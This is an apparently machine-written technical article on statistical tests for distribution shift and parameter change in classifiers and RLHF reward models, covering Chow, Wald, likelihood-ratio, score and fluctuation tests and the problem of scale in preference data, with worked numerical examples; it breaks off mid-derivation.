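# Testing whether a classifier or reward model still behaves the same on a new population

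## What it means for a model to behave the same on a new population

A classifier is a statistical model that assigns an input, such as a loan application or an email, to one of a fixed set of categories. Its developers fit it on labelled cases, whose correct category is already known, and then use it on unlabelled ones. The unlabelled cases often come from a different population, such as another hospital, another country, or the same bank three years later. The population that supplied the fitting data is the source population, and the one the model is then used on is the target population. Economists have long dealt with the same problem in regressions, where they call a change in the parameters over time a structural break. "Behaves the same" has several meanings, and a model can meet one but not another.

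A reward model gives a number to a response to a prompt. Developers of language models use that number to steer further training towards responses that people like. Nobody can read off the true reward of a response, so developers fit the model on preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one that a human or AI judge preferred. The usual link between rewards and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and served at first to rank competitors from paired contests. For responses a and b with rewards r(a) and r(b),

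P(judge prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(a) − r(b). Equal rewards give a probability of 1/2, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as the canonical reward model. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed preferences most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. In that sense a reward model is a classifier of preference pairs, so most tests for classifiers also apply to it.

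Two Bradley-Terry reward models can differ by a constant everywhere and still make identical predictions, because adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability. The scale of the rewards also depends on the judges. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from three assumptions: each response has a fixed utility, each judge adds a personal bias to both utilities and picks the larger sum, and the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. If a new group of judges has biases with twice the spread, the same utilities produce fitted rewards half as large. This changes the model's parameters but not how it ranks responses, and Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to get the ranking right when its job is to pick out the better response.

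The data are also much sparser than in the contests for which the formula was invented. The chatbot arena that Sun and colleagues use as a reference point has more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, while a typical preference dataset uses each response in only one comparison. One comparison is not enough to estimate a separate strength for each response, so the reward has to be a function of features of the text, and that function may have the wrong form.

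### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write X for the input and Y for the label. Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distributions of source and target. Its types are commonly named after the factor that differs.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X), the relation of label to input, stays the same. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) credits the notion to Shimodaira (2000). A clinic that begins to see older patients undergoes covariate shift if age is one of the inputs and patients of any given age fall ill as often as before. Under label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning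 Models via Score Vectors* (Zhang, Bui and Apley, 2022) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts from a patient's details whether a bacterium will resist an antibiotic. New equipment, a change of staff or a seasonal outbreak can change how resistant the hospital's strains are without changing the model's inputs.

Authors use different names for the same kinds of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) lists "population drift" as a synonym for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as synonyms for label shift. Zhang and colleagues call concept shift "concept drift", which is also the term used in much of the literature on monitoring.

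The named types of shift also overlap. Label shift normally changes P(Y|X) too, as a table of shift types in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows. For example, the same cough is stronger evidence of a disease where that disease is more common. Real populations also seldom change in only one factor. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that an epidemic can raise the prevalence of a disease while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms, which breaks the assumptions of both covariate shift and label shift.

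### One classifier, three new populations

Suppose X is 1 half the time in the source population and 0 otherwise. The label Y is 1 with probability 0.1 when X = 0 and with probability 0.8 when X = 1. A classifier that predicts Y = X is wrong in 10% of cases with X = 0 and 20% of cases with X = 1, so its error rate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 15%. A logistic regression fits this population exactly, with an intercept of −2.20 (the log-odds of a positive label at X = 0) and a slope of 3.58 (the rise in log-odds from X = 0 to X = 1). Predicting 1 whenever the fitted probability exceeds 0.5 gives the same classifier.

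Population A is a case of pure covariate shift: X is 1 in 90% of cases and nothing else changes. The error rate rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 19% because A has more of the harder cases, where X is 1. The classifier does no worse than before on either kind of case. Refitting would not help, because even unlimited data from A would give the same intercept and slope.

Population B has the inputs of the source, but the label probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9. The classifier now errs on 20% of cases with X = 0 and 10% of cases with X = 1, and the average is still 15%. The odds of a positive label have multiplied by 2.25 at both inputs, so the logistic intercept rises by 0.81, the natural logarithm of 2.25, and the slope stays where it was. (A label shift that took the share of positive labels from 45% to about 65% would produce the same two probabilities. It would also take the share of cases with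 X = 1 from 50% to 64%, which does not happen in B.)

In population C the label probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6, and the error rate is 35%. The inputs have the same distribution as in the source, so the classifier predicts 1 just as often. The overall share of positive labels is also the same, 45%. Someone who tracked inputs, predictions and label totals separately would find nothing wrong.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a change that doesn't reduce accuracy can still matter because an updated model would predict better. In population B, refitting improves the predicted probabilities but not the predicted labels. The refitted model still gives a probability below one half at X = 0 and above one half at X = 1, so it predicts the same labels and has the same 15% error rate. But refitting lowers log loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label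 that occurred, from 0.453 to 0.413. The difference of about 0.04 is the excess loss, which is the loss of the source model on the target population minus that of the same kind of model refitted there. This difference would matter for a bank that sets interest rates by predicted risk, but not for a spam filter that only accepts or rejects.

### Four hypotheses

Each of the following can pass for the claim that a model still behaves the same:

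- Equal input distribution: P(X) is the same in source and target.
- Equal relation: P(Y|X) is the same at every input that occurs.
- Equal best-fitting parameters: the parameters that would fit each population best, given unlimited data, coincide.
- Equal risk: the source model has the same expected loss, for example the same error rate, on both populations.

A model has best-fitting parameters even if its form is wrong. In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) define them as the values that minimise the expected loss, such as the negative log-likelihood, under the data's true joint distribution. They treat the model only as a way to suggest a loss to minimise.

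Whether risk is equal depends on the choice of loss. In B, the error rate stays the same but log loss rises. People who monitor systems also tend to relax the requirement of equal risk. Podkopaev and Ramdas test the hypothesis that the target risk exceeds the source risk by no more than a tolerance fixed in advance, so an improvement or a small increase in risk counts as benign. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise compares a source risk with the model's average risk on the cases seen so far.

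If the input distribution and the relation are both equal, the joint distributions are equal, and so are the parameters and the risk for any loss. Equal input distributions alone don't guarantee any of the other equalities, as population C shows. Population A has the same relation and the same parameters but a higher error rate, so even those two together don't guarantee equal risk. Risk can stay equal when the relation and parameters change, as in B, and also when the inputs change. For example, Podkopaev and Ramdas draw two classes from Gaussian distributions centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), each with unit variance, and cut the share of the right-hand class from 70% to 30%. A classifier that splits the plane where the first coordinate is zero misclassifies 2.3% of each class, so its error rate is 2.3% whatever the mix.

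It is easy to test the wrong hypothesis by applying a standard two-sample test to inputs and labels together. This tests whether the joint distributions are equal. *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) stresses that this differs from testing whether the relation between inputs and labels is the same whenever the input distributions may differ. With enough cases, the test would reject in A even though the relation is unchanged.

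Whether the same relation means the same parameters depends on the form of the model. If the form is right in both populations, and different parameter values can be distinguished from the data, the relation is the same exactly when the parameters are the same. The logistic regression in the example always has the right form, because it has two parameters for two probabilities. If the form is wrong, this equivalence fails. It can also fail when a model covers only part of the relation. Zhang and colleagues note that a regression fitted by squared error represents only the mean of Y given X, so the same parameters remain best if the spread of Y changes but its mean does not.

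### When new inputs alone move the parameters

Two populations can have the same relation between X and Y but different best-fitting parameters. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) gives the condition for linear regression. Among populations that share the same true curve for the mean of Y given X, the best-fitting line depends on the distribution of X if and only if that curve is not straight. A straight line cannot match a bent curve everywhere, so the best fit depends on where the inputs lie.

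Adding one more input value to the running example shows this. Let X also take the value 2, where the probability of a positive label is 0.8, the same as at X = 1. A logistic regression that is linear in X cannot reproduce all three probabilities, so its best fit depends on how often each value of X occurs, even though P(Y|X) is the same in every population. If only 0 and 1 occur, the best fit has an intercept of −2.20 and a slope of 3.58, as before. If only 1 and 2 occur, the slope is zero, because the label probability is 0.8 at both values. If all three occur, the slope is between zero and 3.58, depending on their proportions.

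This limits a claim Zhang and colleagues make about their method. They monitor the score vector, the gradient of one case's log-likelihood with respect to the parameters, and say that its mean changes if and only if the relation changes, so new inputs alone leave it at zero. Their proof that the mean is zero assumes the model has the right form, which makes the mean zero at each input separately. If the form is wrong, the mean is only guaranteed to be zero when averaged over the source inputs. Suppose a developer fits the logistic regression on data where X is only 0 or 1, then applies it where X is sometimes 2. At X = 2 the model predicts a positive label with probability 0.993, but the true probability is 0.8, so the mean score moves away from zero even though the relation has not changed. Zhang and colleagues do discuss models of the wrong form, and they report a simulation in which their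 method still beats one based on prediction errors. That is evidence that the method detects real changes, but it does not show whether an alarm means the relation has changed when the inputs have changed too.

It is hard to say how often this matters in practice. Buja and colleagues observe that a model looks better specified over a narrow range of inputs, because a short stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight. They also observe that the effect can become almost impossible to diagnose from summary statistics when there are many inputs, as there are in reward models. If a reward model's features miss something that judges care about, a new mix of prompts could change its best-fitting weights even if the judges' tastes stayed the same.

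### What a test controls

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, here one of the four equalities, and raises an alarm when the data would be improbable if that hypothesis were true. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis holds. Users choose a ceiling for it beforehand, often 5%. Power is the probability of an alarm when a change of a stated size is present, and it normally grows with the size of the change and the number of cases. The absence of an alarm may mean that nothing has changed, that there were too few cases to detect a change, or that the change is of a kind the null hypothesis doesn't cover. For example, the model makes more errors on population A, but the relation there is unchanged, so a valid test of equal relation run at a 5% false-alarm rate will raise an alarm at most 5% of the time, however many cases it has.

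It is also surprisingly hard to test whether two populations share the same relation between inputs and outputs. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, prove that with continuous inputs and no further assumptions, a test that keeps its false-alarm rate to 5% has at most 5% power against any change, which is no better than an alarm set off at random. The rough reason is that no exact input value appears twice, so a single, sufficiently jagged relation shared by both populations could have produced both samples. Comparing input distributions doesn't have this problem. Comparing relations requires an assumption, such as smoothness or a parametric form. Assuming a parametric form turns the task into a test of equal parameters, and a change in the inputs alone can then set off the alarm.

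In the running example, X takes only two values and the logistic form is exact, so neither problem arises. The table shows whether each hypothesis holds in each of the three populations, with risk measured by error rate.

| Null hypothesis | Population A | Population B | Population C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal input distribution | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Equal relation of label to input | Holds | Fails | Fails |
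| Equal best-fitting parameters | Holds | Fails (intercept up 0.81) | Fails (intercept up 1.35, slope down 2.33) |
| Equal risk (15% in the source) | Fails (19%) | Holds (15%) | Fails (35%) |

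## Testing whether two populations share the same parameters

A test of equal parameters needs labelled cases from both populations. The developer fits the same kind of model to each sample and compares the estimates. Because both samples are finite, the estimates will differ even when the populations are identical. The test therefore has to check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

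### Chow's test for linear regressions

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, solved this problem for linear regression. One regression, fitted to both samples together, leaves a sum of squared residuals S_joint (a residual is the gap between an observed and a predicted value). Two separate regressions leave the sums S₁ and S₂. Separate regressions have more freedom to follow the data, so S₁ + S₂ never exceeds S_joint even if the populations are the same. What matters is whether the improvement is larger than the extra freedom would produce by itself. With k coefficients, counting the intercept, and samples of n₁ and n₂ cases,

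F = [(S_joint − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2k)].

The numerator is the reduction in the sum of squared residuals per extra coefficient, and the denominator estimates the variance of the errors. If the coefficients are equal and the errors are independent and normal with one common variance, this ratio follows the F distribution with k and n₁ + n₂ − 2k degrees of freedom. Suppose separate regressions with three coefficients on 50 and 40 cases have sums of squared residuals of 60 and 50, and the joint regression has 130. Then F = (20/3) / (110/84) = 5.1. The 5% critical value is about 2.7, so the test rejects equality of the coefficients.

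Sometimes the second sample is too small for a regression of its own. If it has no more cases than there are coefficients, a separate regression can pass through every point, which leaves no residuals to compare. Chow's predictive version avoids the second regression. For m new cases,

F = [(S_joint − S₁) / m] / [S₁ / (n₁ − k)],

with m and n₁ − k degrees of freedom. It measures how much the joint regression has to give up on the old cases, and still misses on the new ones, compared with a regression on the old cases alone. When m is 1, the test amounts to checking whether the new case falls inside the old regression's prediction interval. The encyclopedia entry *Chow Test* reports that students in the 1960s found Chow's paper hard to follow, and that the test spread after Franklin Fisher showed in 1970 that all its versions are ordinary F tests.

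Wrongly assuming a common error variance can badly distort the test when the samples differ in size. In the simplest regression, which has only an intercept, the test compares two means. If the source sample has 1,000 cases, the target sample has 100, and the target errors have four times the variance, the F statistic is on average 2.9 times too large, and a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm about 25% of the time. This happens because most of the uncertainty about the difference comes from the small, noisy sample, while the denominator of F comes mostly from the large, less noisy one. If the target errors instead have a quarter of the source variance, the false-alarm rate drops below 0.1% and the test loses much of its power. The distortion nearly disappears when the samples are the same size.

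### Wald, likelihood-ratio and score tests

A classifier's labels violate the assumption of a common variance, because a label that is positive with probability p has variance p(1 − p). The three standard tests for models fitted by maximum likelihood don't need this assumption. In large samples, if the model has the right form and the parameters are equal, each test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom.

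The Wald test compares the two sets of estimates directly:

W = (θ̂_T − θ̂_S)ᵀ (V_S + V_T)⁻¹ (θ̂_T − θ̂_S).

Here θ̂_S and θ̂_T are the estimates from the source and target samples, and V_S and V_T are their estimated covariance matrices. With a single parameter, W is the squared difference between the two estimates divided by the sum of their squared standard errors.

The likelihood-ratio test is the test most closely related to Chow's. Its statistic is twice the increase in log-likelihood from fitting separate parameters to each sample instead of one shared set.

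The score test starts from the joint fit, at which the score vectors of all the cases sum to zero. If one set of parameters suits both populations, the score vectors of the target cases should also sum to roughly zero by themselves. Call their sum s. The source cases then sum to −s, and the statistic is

LM = sᵀ (I_S⁻¹ + I_T⁻¹) s,

where I_S and I_T are the information matrices of the two samples, which measure how sharply each sample pins down the parameters.

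The Wald test needs a separate model fitted to each population but no joint fit, so a developer who has kept the source estimates and their covariance matrix can run it after the source data are gone. The score test needs only the joint fit, and the likelihood-ratio test needs the joint fit and both separate fits.

Population B from the running example is a good test case because its label probabilities rise from 0.1 and 0.8 to 0.2 and 0.9 while the classifier's error rate stays at 15%. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled cases from each population, 500 at each input value, and the label proportions in the samples match the true probabilities. The log-odds of a positive label rise by 0.811 at both inputs. An estimate of log-odds from n cases has a sampling variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)), which is 0.0222 when p is 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.0125 when p is 0.2 or 0.8. Each input contributes 0.811² / (0.0222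 + 0.0125) = 18.9, so W is 37.9. The 5% critical value with 2 degrees of freedom is 5.99. If the parameters were equal, a statistic this large would occur about six times in a billion. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 39.9 and the score statistic is 39.2.

In the same 2,000 cases, the expected number of mistakes is 150 in each sample. The difference between the two error rates therefore has an expected value of zero, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so comparing them flags a difference no more often than it would if nothing had changed.

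Testing coefficients one at a time can also lose evidence. In this example, the intercept alone gives a statistic of 18.9, half the joint figure, and the slope alone gives zero. The joint statistic is larger because the sampling errors in the two are linked, so a sample that overstates the intercept usually understates the slope. A higher intercept with an unchanged slope is therefore stronger evidence of a difference than the higher intercept considered alone.

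All three tests can be unreliable in small samples, and the Wald test fails most visibly. If every target case with X = 1 happens to be positive, the fitted log-odds for those cases become infinite and W has no usable value, while the likelihood-ratio statistic stays finite. However, the Wald test is easier to adapt to a model of the wrong form. Its usual covariance matrices assume that the form is right, but replacing them with "sandwich" estimates, which use the observed variation of the score vectors, gives a large-sample test of equal best-fitting parameters even when the form is wrong. A rejection is still ambiguous in that case, because a change in the inputs alone can move the best-fitting parameters of a model with the wrong form.

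### A break at an unknown date

So far the developer has known where one population ends and the other begins. A bank with five years of loans in date order may suspect that something changed but not know when. It could use a supremum test, which splits the series at every possible date, computes a Wald statistic for each split, and takes the largest. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) derives the large-sample distributions of this statistic and its score and likelihood-ratio versions for a wide class of models.

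Ordinary critical values are too low for a supremum test because the largest of many statistics exceeds any given value more often than one statistic chosen beforehand. The standard theory also fails, because the break date is a parameter that exists only if there was a break. If nothing changed, the estimated date doesn't converge to any one date as the sample grows.

The test must also exclude dates near either end, because a split there leaves too few cases to fit a model on one side. Andrews recommended trimming 15% from each end when there is no better information. With two parameters and this trimming, the 5% critical value is 11.72, roughly twice the ordinary 5.99. It rises to 12.80 with only 5% trimming, because the maximum is then taken over more dates. If the midpoint is the only candidate, the simulated value is 5.97, which matches the ordinary value within simulation error.

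These figures come from Andrews's corrigendum of the same title (2003). The original critical values for eight parameters were too small, so with 15% trimming a nominal 5% test raised false alarms 8.4% of the time. Andrews also recomputed the other entries with 100,000 simulations each instead of 10,000. Anyone using an old copy of the table, or software that copied it, should check the entry for eight parameters.

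The manual page for *estat sbsingle*, a command in the statistics package Stata, has an example that predicts the interest rate on overnight loans between American banks from the rate's previous value and inflation, using 222 quarters of data from 1955 to 2010. The largest Wald statistic across the candidate dates is 14.20, at the end of 1980. An analyst who had chosen that quarter in advance would compare 14.20 with a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and get a p-value of 0.003. Allowing for the search over dates raises the p-value to 0.044.

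The same page also covers tests that average the statistics over all dates, either directly or after an exponential transformation that gives more weight to large values. It describes supremum tests as much less powerful than these, yet in its own example the supremum test rejects and the average test doesn't (p = 0.147). One series can't settle which test is more powerful, but because the tests can disagree, an analyst should choose one before seeing the results. The supremum test has the practical advantage of estimating the break date. Andrews showed that it also has some power against any pattern of changing parameters, including gradual drift as well as sudden breaks.

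Published tables of critical values assume that information about the parameters builds up evenly over the series, which may not hold under covariate shift. If the inputs change halfway, one half may be far more informative than the other, and the tabulated values are no longer exact even if the relation of label to input is constant. The analyst can instead find the critical value with a bootstrap, which keeps every input in its original place, draws new labels from the jointly fitted model, recomputes the largest statistic, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The critical value is the 95th percentile of the results. This relies on the jointly fitted model having the right form. Shuffling the cases into random order is simpler but less suitable, because it tests whether the whole joint distribution of inputs and labels stayed the same, and can therefore reject because of a change in the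 inputs alone.

### Cumulated score vectors

Supremum tests based on Wald or likelihood-ratio statistics need two new fits for every candidate date. The score version needs only one fit to the full series, as Zeileis (2005) points out in *A Unified Approach to Structural Change Tests Based on F Statistics*. It is one of the fluctuation tests that Zeileis and Hornik (2007) set out for a general class of models in *Generalized M‐fluctuation tests for parameter instability*.

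The analyst fits the model once to all n cases and computes each case's score vector at the estimates. Adding these vectors in time order gives a running sum for each parameter. Each sum starts and ends at zero because the estimates make the scores total zero. The analyst then rescales the sums to remove the correlation between parameters. If the parameters are constant, the rescaled sums behave in large samples like Brownian bridges, which are continuous-time random walks tied to zero at both ends. A change in the parameters pushes the sums away from zero, and a single break produces a peak near its date.

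The tests in this family differ in how they reduce the path to one number. The supremum score test squares the path's distance from zero at each time t (as a fraction of the series), divides by t(1 − t) because a bridge naturally varies most in the middle, and takes the maximum. The Nyblom–Hansen test averages the squared distance over time without that weighting, and is meant for parameters that wander steadily. A third test takes the maximum for each parameter separately, so it also indicates which parameter changed.

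Some popular versions use only part of the score vector. The CUSUM test adds up only the residuals, which in a logistic regression are the intercept's component of the score. Suppose 1,000 source cases are followed by 1,000 from population C, and the label probability changes from 0.1 to 0.3 at X = 0 and from 0.8 to 0.6 at X = 1. The joint fit gives 0.2 and 0.7. Among the source cases, the average residual is −0.1 at X = 0 and +0.1 at X = 1. These cancel, as do the residuals in the second half, where the signs are reversed, so the expected sum of residuals stays at zero throughout. The slope's component is the residual multiplied by X, so it includes only the cases with X = 1. Its running sum climbs to about 50 by the thousandth case and then falls back to zero. If the parameters were stable, its standard deviation at the thousandth case would be about 7. An analyst who tested only the residuals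 would miss a change that raised the error rate from 15% to 35%.

Free software covers most of these tests. Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues describe the R package *strucchange*, which includes Chow-type F tests and fluctuation tests for linear regression. The package also has a function for other models, and its help page, *Generalized Empirical M-Fluctuation Processes*, includes an example that applies the method to homicide counts in Boston.

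### A test for reward models with frozen features

The same tests carry over to reward models once the features are fixed. Let h(x, y) be a vector of d features that a frozen network computes from prompt x and response y, and let the reward be a weighted sum, r(x, y) = w · h(x, y). *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) makes this assumption and describes it as standard in recent theory. For responses a and b, the difference of rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula is then

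w · h(x, a) − w · h(x, b) = w · z, where z = h(x, a) − h(x, b).

The model is therefore a logistic regression with z as the input, the preference as the label and no intercept. Swapping the two responses flips both the label and the sign of z, so the order doesn't affect the fit. An intercept would mean that judges favour whichever response comes first. If Y is 1 when the judge prefers a and p is the fitted probability, the score vector of one pair is (Y − p)z. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) derives the same gradient, with an added penalty on large weights. The information matrix is the sum of p(1 − p)zzᵀ over the pairs. The Wald, likelihood-ratio and score tests need only the model, the score vectors and the information matrix. Each test has d degrees of freedom, where d is the number of features whose weights the data can determine. If the pairs come in time order,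 the supremum and fluctuation tests also apply.

This is derived from standard results, and published applications to reward models seem to be rare, if there are any. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that existing tools for statistical inference carry over to preference learning, but the tools it discusses are confidence intervals for rewards and rankings. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the estimated reward parameters and the estimated parameters for how judges differ are jointly approximately normal in large samples, which is the main requirement for a Wald test. The proof also shows that allowing for differences between judges adds a term to the variance. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) builds preference data with a change at a known time and uses the data to train models that adapt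 to the change.

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) presents the nearest published test. It checks whether two sets of pairwise comparisons have the same distribution, with almost no assumptions about that distribution. On real data, the test showed that people's direct comparisons differ from comparisons inferred from their ratings. Its null hypothesis is broader than equal reward parameters, so a rejection doesn't show which feature of a response judges now value differently.

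Several practical conditions decide whether the derived test is valid:

- The features must be the same in both fits. If a developer retrains the whole network on each population, the two final layers put weights on different features, and comparing those weights is meaningless.
- Neither sample should include pairs that the developer used to train the feature network. The network will have adapted to those pairs, so they look more predictable than new ones and their weights come out too large.
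- A penalty on large weights can create a difference by itself. With the same penalty, a fit on 1,000 pairs shrinks its weights more than a fit on 100,000.
- Pairs that share a judge or a prompt are not independent. The covariance matrices have to allow for this, or the false-alarm rate will be too high.

The number of features is perhaps the largest obstacle. The last layer of a language model can have several thousand, and with fewer pairs than features, a logistic regression can usually predict every label perfectly, in which case no finite estimates exist. A developer can first reduce the features to a few dozen combinations, using data kept out of the test, but the test will then miss any change outside those combinations. There is some theory for large numbers of parameters. *Likelihood ratio tests in random graph models with increasing dimensions* (2023) proves that in the original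 Bradley–Terry model, with one strength per competitor, a normalised likelihood-ratio statistic is approximately normal even as the number of tested strengths grows. That result concerns competitors who meet in many contests, unlike typical preference data.

### Noisier judges and the problem of scale

If a test on a reward model rejects the hypothesis that two populations share the same parameters, the judges in the new population may value different things, or they may value the same things but choose less consistently. A difference in logistic coefficients can reflect either change, because each coefficient combines the strength of a preference with the consistency of the choices.

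Two populations can have different logistic regression coefficients even when the true effects are the same. Allison (1999) explained why in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*. A binary outcome can be treated as the sign of a hidden quantity, α · x + σε, where α holds the true effects, ε is standard logistic noise and σ is the scale of the noise. Only the sign is visible, and dividing the expression by σ doesn't change it, so logistic regression estimates β = α/σ. If σ doubles and α stays the same, every coefficient halves. Swait and Louviere (1993) had made the same point in *The Role of the Scale Parameter* about models of consumer choice, where the hidden quantity is a difference in utility. In Sun and colleagues' derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula, the spread of the judges' biases corresponds to σ. The formula follows, for instance, if the biases are independent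 draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, with one common scale.

Allison compared promotion to associate professor among 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Each published article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women, and the difference was significant in a Wald test (5.37 on 1 degree of freedom). But all the women's coefficients were smaller in magnitude than the men's, as they would be if unmeasured factors mattered more in women's careers. Allison fitted a model in which the effects are the same for both sexes and only the amount of noise differs.

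His log-likelihoods give a likelihood-ratio statistic of 11.60 on 5 degrees of freedom for separate slopes for each sex against equal slopes, just above the 5% critical value of 11.07. A difference in noise alone accounts for 4.50 of this on 1 degree of freedom. The remaining 7.10, on 4 degrees of freedom, isn't significant (p = 0.13). The apparent difference in how much men and women benefit from publishing could therefore be a difference in noise, but a test on a few hundred people could easily miss a real difference.

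A reward model's weights can also differ between populations in overall scale or in relative size. Suppose two features have weights 2 and 1 in the source population. If the judges in the target population are twice as noisy, the weights become 1 and 0.5, and every ranking stays the same. If the judges' priorities swap instead, the weights become 1 and 2, and some rankings reverse. For example, if one response is a unit better on the first feature and another is a unit better on the second, the first response scores one point higher under the source weights but one point lower under the target weights.

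A test of equal weights rejects in both cases. To tell them apart, the developer can test whether the target weights are the source weights multiplied by a positive constant. This test has d − 1 degrees of freedom and requires fitting a joint model in which the target population has its own multiplier. The table gives likelihood-ratio statistics for 1,000 pairs from each population. Half the pairs differ by one unit of the first feature only, half differ by one unit of the second only, and the sample proportions match the true probabilities. The error rate is the share of pairs on which the source model disagrees with the judge.

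| Target weights | Test of equal weights (critical value 5.99) | Test of proportional weights (critical value 3.84) | Error rate of source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5): noisier judges | 50 | 0 | Rises from 19% to 32% |
| (1, 2): swapped priorities | 73 | 73 | Stays at 19% |

The error rate is misleading in both rows. It rises by 13 points when the source model still ranks every pair of responses correctly, because noisier judges are harder for any model to predict. It doesn't change when the priorities swap, because the swap would only show up in pairs that force a choice between the two features, and none of these pairs do.

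*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) similarly removes the effect of scale when comparing preference datasets. It tries a range of positive multipliers on the true reward and uses the one that best fits each dataset.

Whether a difference in scale should be removed or counted as a real difference depends on how the developer uses the model. Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, argue that Allison's problem exists only for people who care about the hidden quantity. Someone who cares about promotion itself can compare the coefficients directly, because the odds of promotion do respond less to articles in one group. They looked at 84 papers with binary outcomes that cited the literature on the problem, and found none that distinguished the observed outcome from a hidden one. But they note that the hidden quantity can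 be the real object of interest in choice models, where it is a difference in utilities.

Reward models fall under that exception when they only have to rank responses, so the test of proportional weights is the right one. Scale matters again when developers train a language model to increase its reward, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Halving all the rewards has the same effect on that trade-off as doubling the penalty. Refitting the reward model on noisier judges shrinks the rewards, so if the developer doesn't change the penalty, the language model will stay closer to its starting point.

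The test of proportional weights can't detect a real change that multiplies all the weights by the same factor, however large the sample, and Allison concedes that there is no way round this. It also can't identify which weight changed without a further assumption. If the weights go from (2, 1) to (2, 2), the judges may care twice as much about the second feature, or they may care half as much about the first and have become half as noisy. We can be certain only that the ratio changed. Allison proposes assuming that some coefficients stayed the same, but Kuha and Mills object that this merely moves an untestable assumption from one part of the model to another. Their objection seems right for individual weights, though it doesn't affect the test of whether all the ratios stayed the same.

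Noise doesn't always shrink the weights evenly, either. Suppose 20% of the target judges click at random and the rest are like the source judges. On the pairs in the table, the preference probabilities fall from 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.80 and 0.68, which corresponds to weights of 1.42 and 0.78. The ratio drops from 2 to 1.82 because random clicking distorts clear-cut preferences the most. With enough pairs, the test of proportional weights would reject proportionality even though nobody's priorities have changed. According to *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, some researchers attribute much of the variation between people's weights in consumer choice studies to differences in scale alone. How far that holds for people who label responses would have to be measured.

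### Offsets that depend only on the prompt

A change in reward that depends only on the prompt can't be detected from preference pairs. Suppose the target population's reward for response y to prompt x is r(x, y) + g(x) instead of r(x, y). Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so g(x) cancels from the difference and every preference probability stays the same. Adding a constant to all rewards therefore leaves the predictions unchanged even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt.

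A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its length or topic, has a difference of zero in every pair of responses. The data therefore contain no information about its weight, and the information matrix has no inverse, so the developer has to drop the feature before running a Wald test. A feature that combines the prompt and the response, such as the product of "medical prompt" and "length of response", can differ between two responses to the same prompt. The weight of this product captures whether judges value brevity more in medical answers than elsewhere, and the tests can detect a change in it.

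The offset matters only when someone compares rewards across prompts, for example by withholding every response whose reward is below 2, or by tracking the average reward from month to month. If people in the target population found every answer to a legal question 3 units worse but still ranked the answers as before, preference pairs would not reveal the change, however many the developer collected, because each pair compares responses to the same prompt. The developer would keep releasing answers that should now score below 2. To estimate the offset, the developer needs labels that are comparable across prompts, such as ratings of single responses on a fixed scale.

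## Watching for parameter change as labelled cases arrive

Fluctuation tests examine a finished series once, but a developer whose model is in use receives labelled cases continually and wants to know soon after the parameters change. Refitting the model after every case would be slow, and a fit to only the latest cases would be too noisy to compare with the original. Zhang and colleagues instead keep the parameters at their source estimates, compute the score vector of each new case at those values, and plot a running average of these vectors on a control chart, which is a plot with alarm limits.

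### Why the average score vector moves

In logistic regression, the score vector of one case is (Y − p₀(x))x, where p₀(x) is the fitted probability of a positive label and x includes a constant 1 for the intercept. If the model has the right form and nothing has changed, Y equals p₀(x) on average at every input, so the mean score vector is zero.

Now suppose the true parameters change by Δ, and the probability of a positive label becomes p₁(x). The mean score vector becomes the average of (p₁(x) − p₀(x))x. For a small change, p₁(x) − p₀(x) is approximately p₀(x)(1 − p₀(x)) times xᵀΔ, so

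E[s] ≈ E[p₀(x)(1 − p₀(x))xxᵀ] Δ = I Δ.

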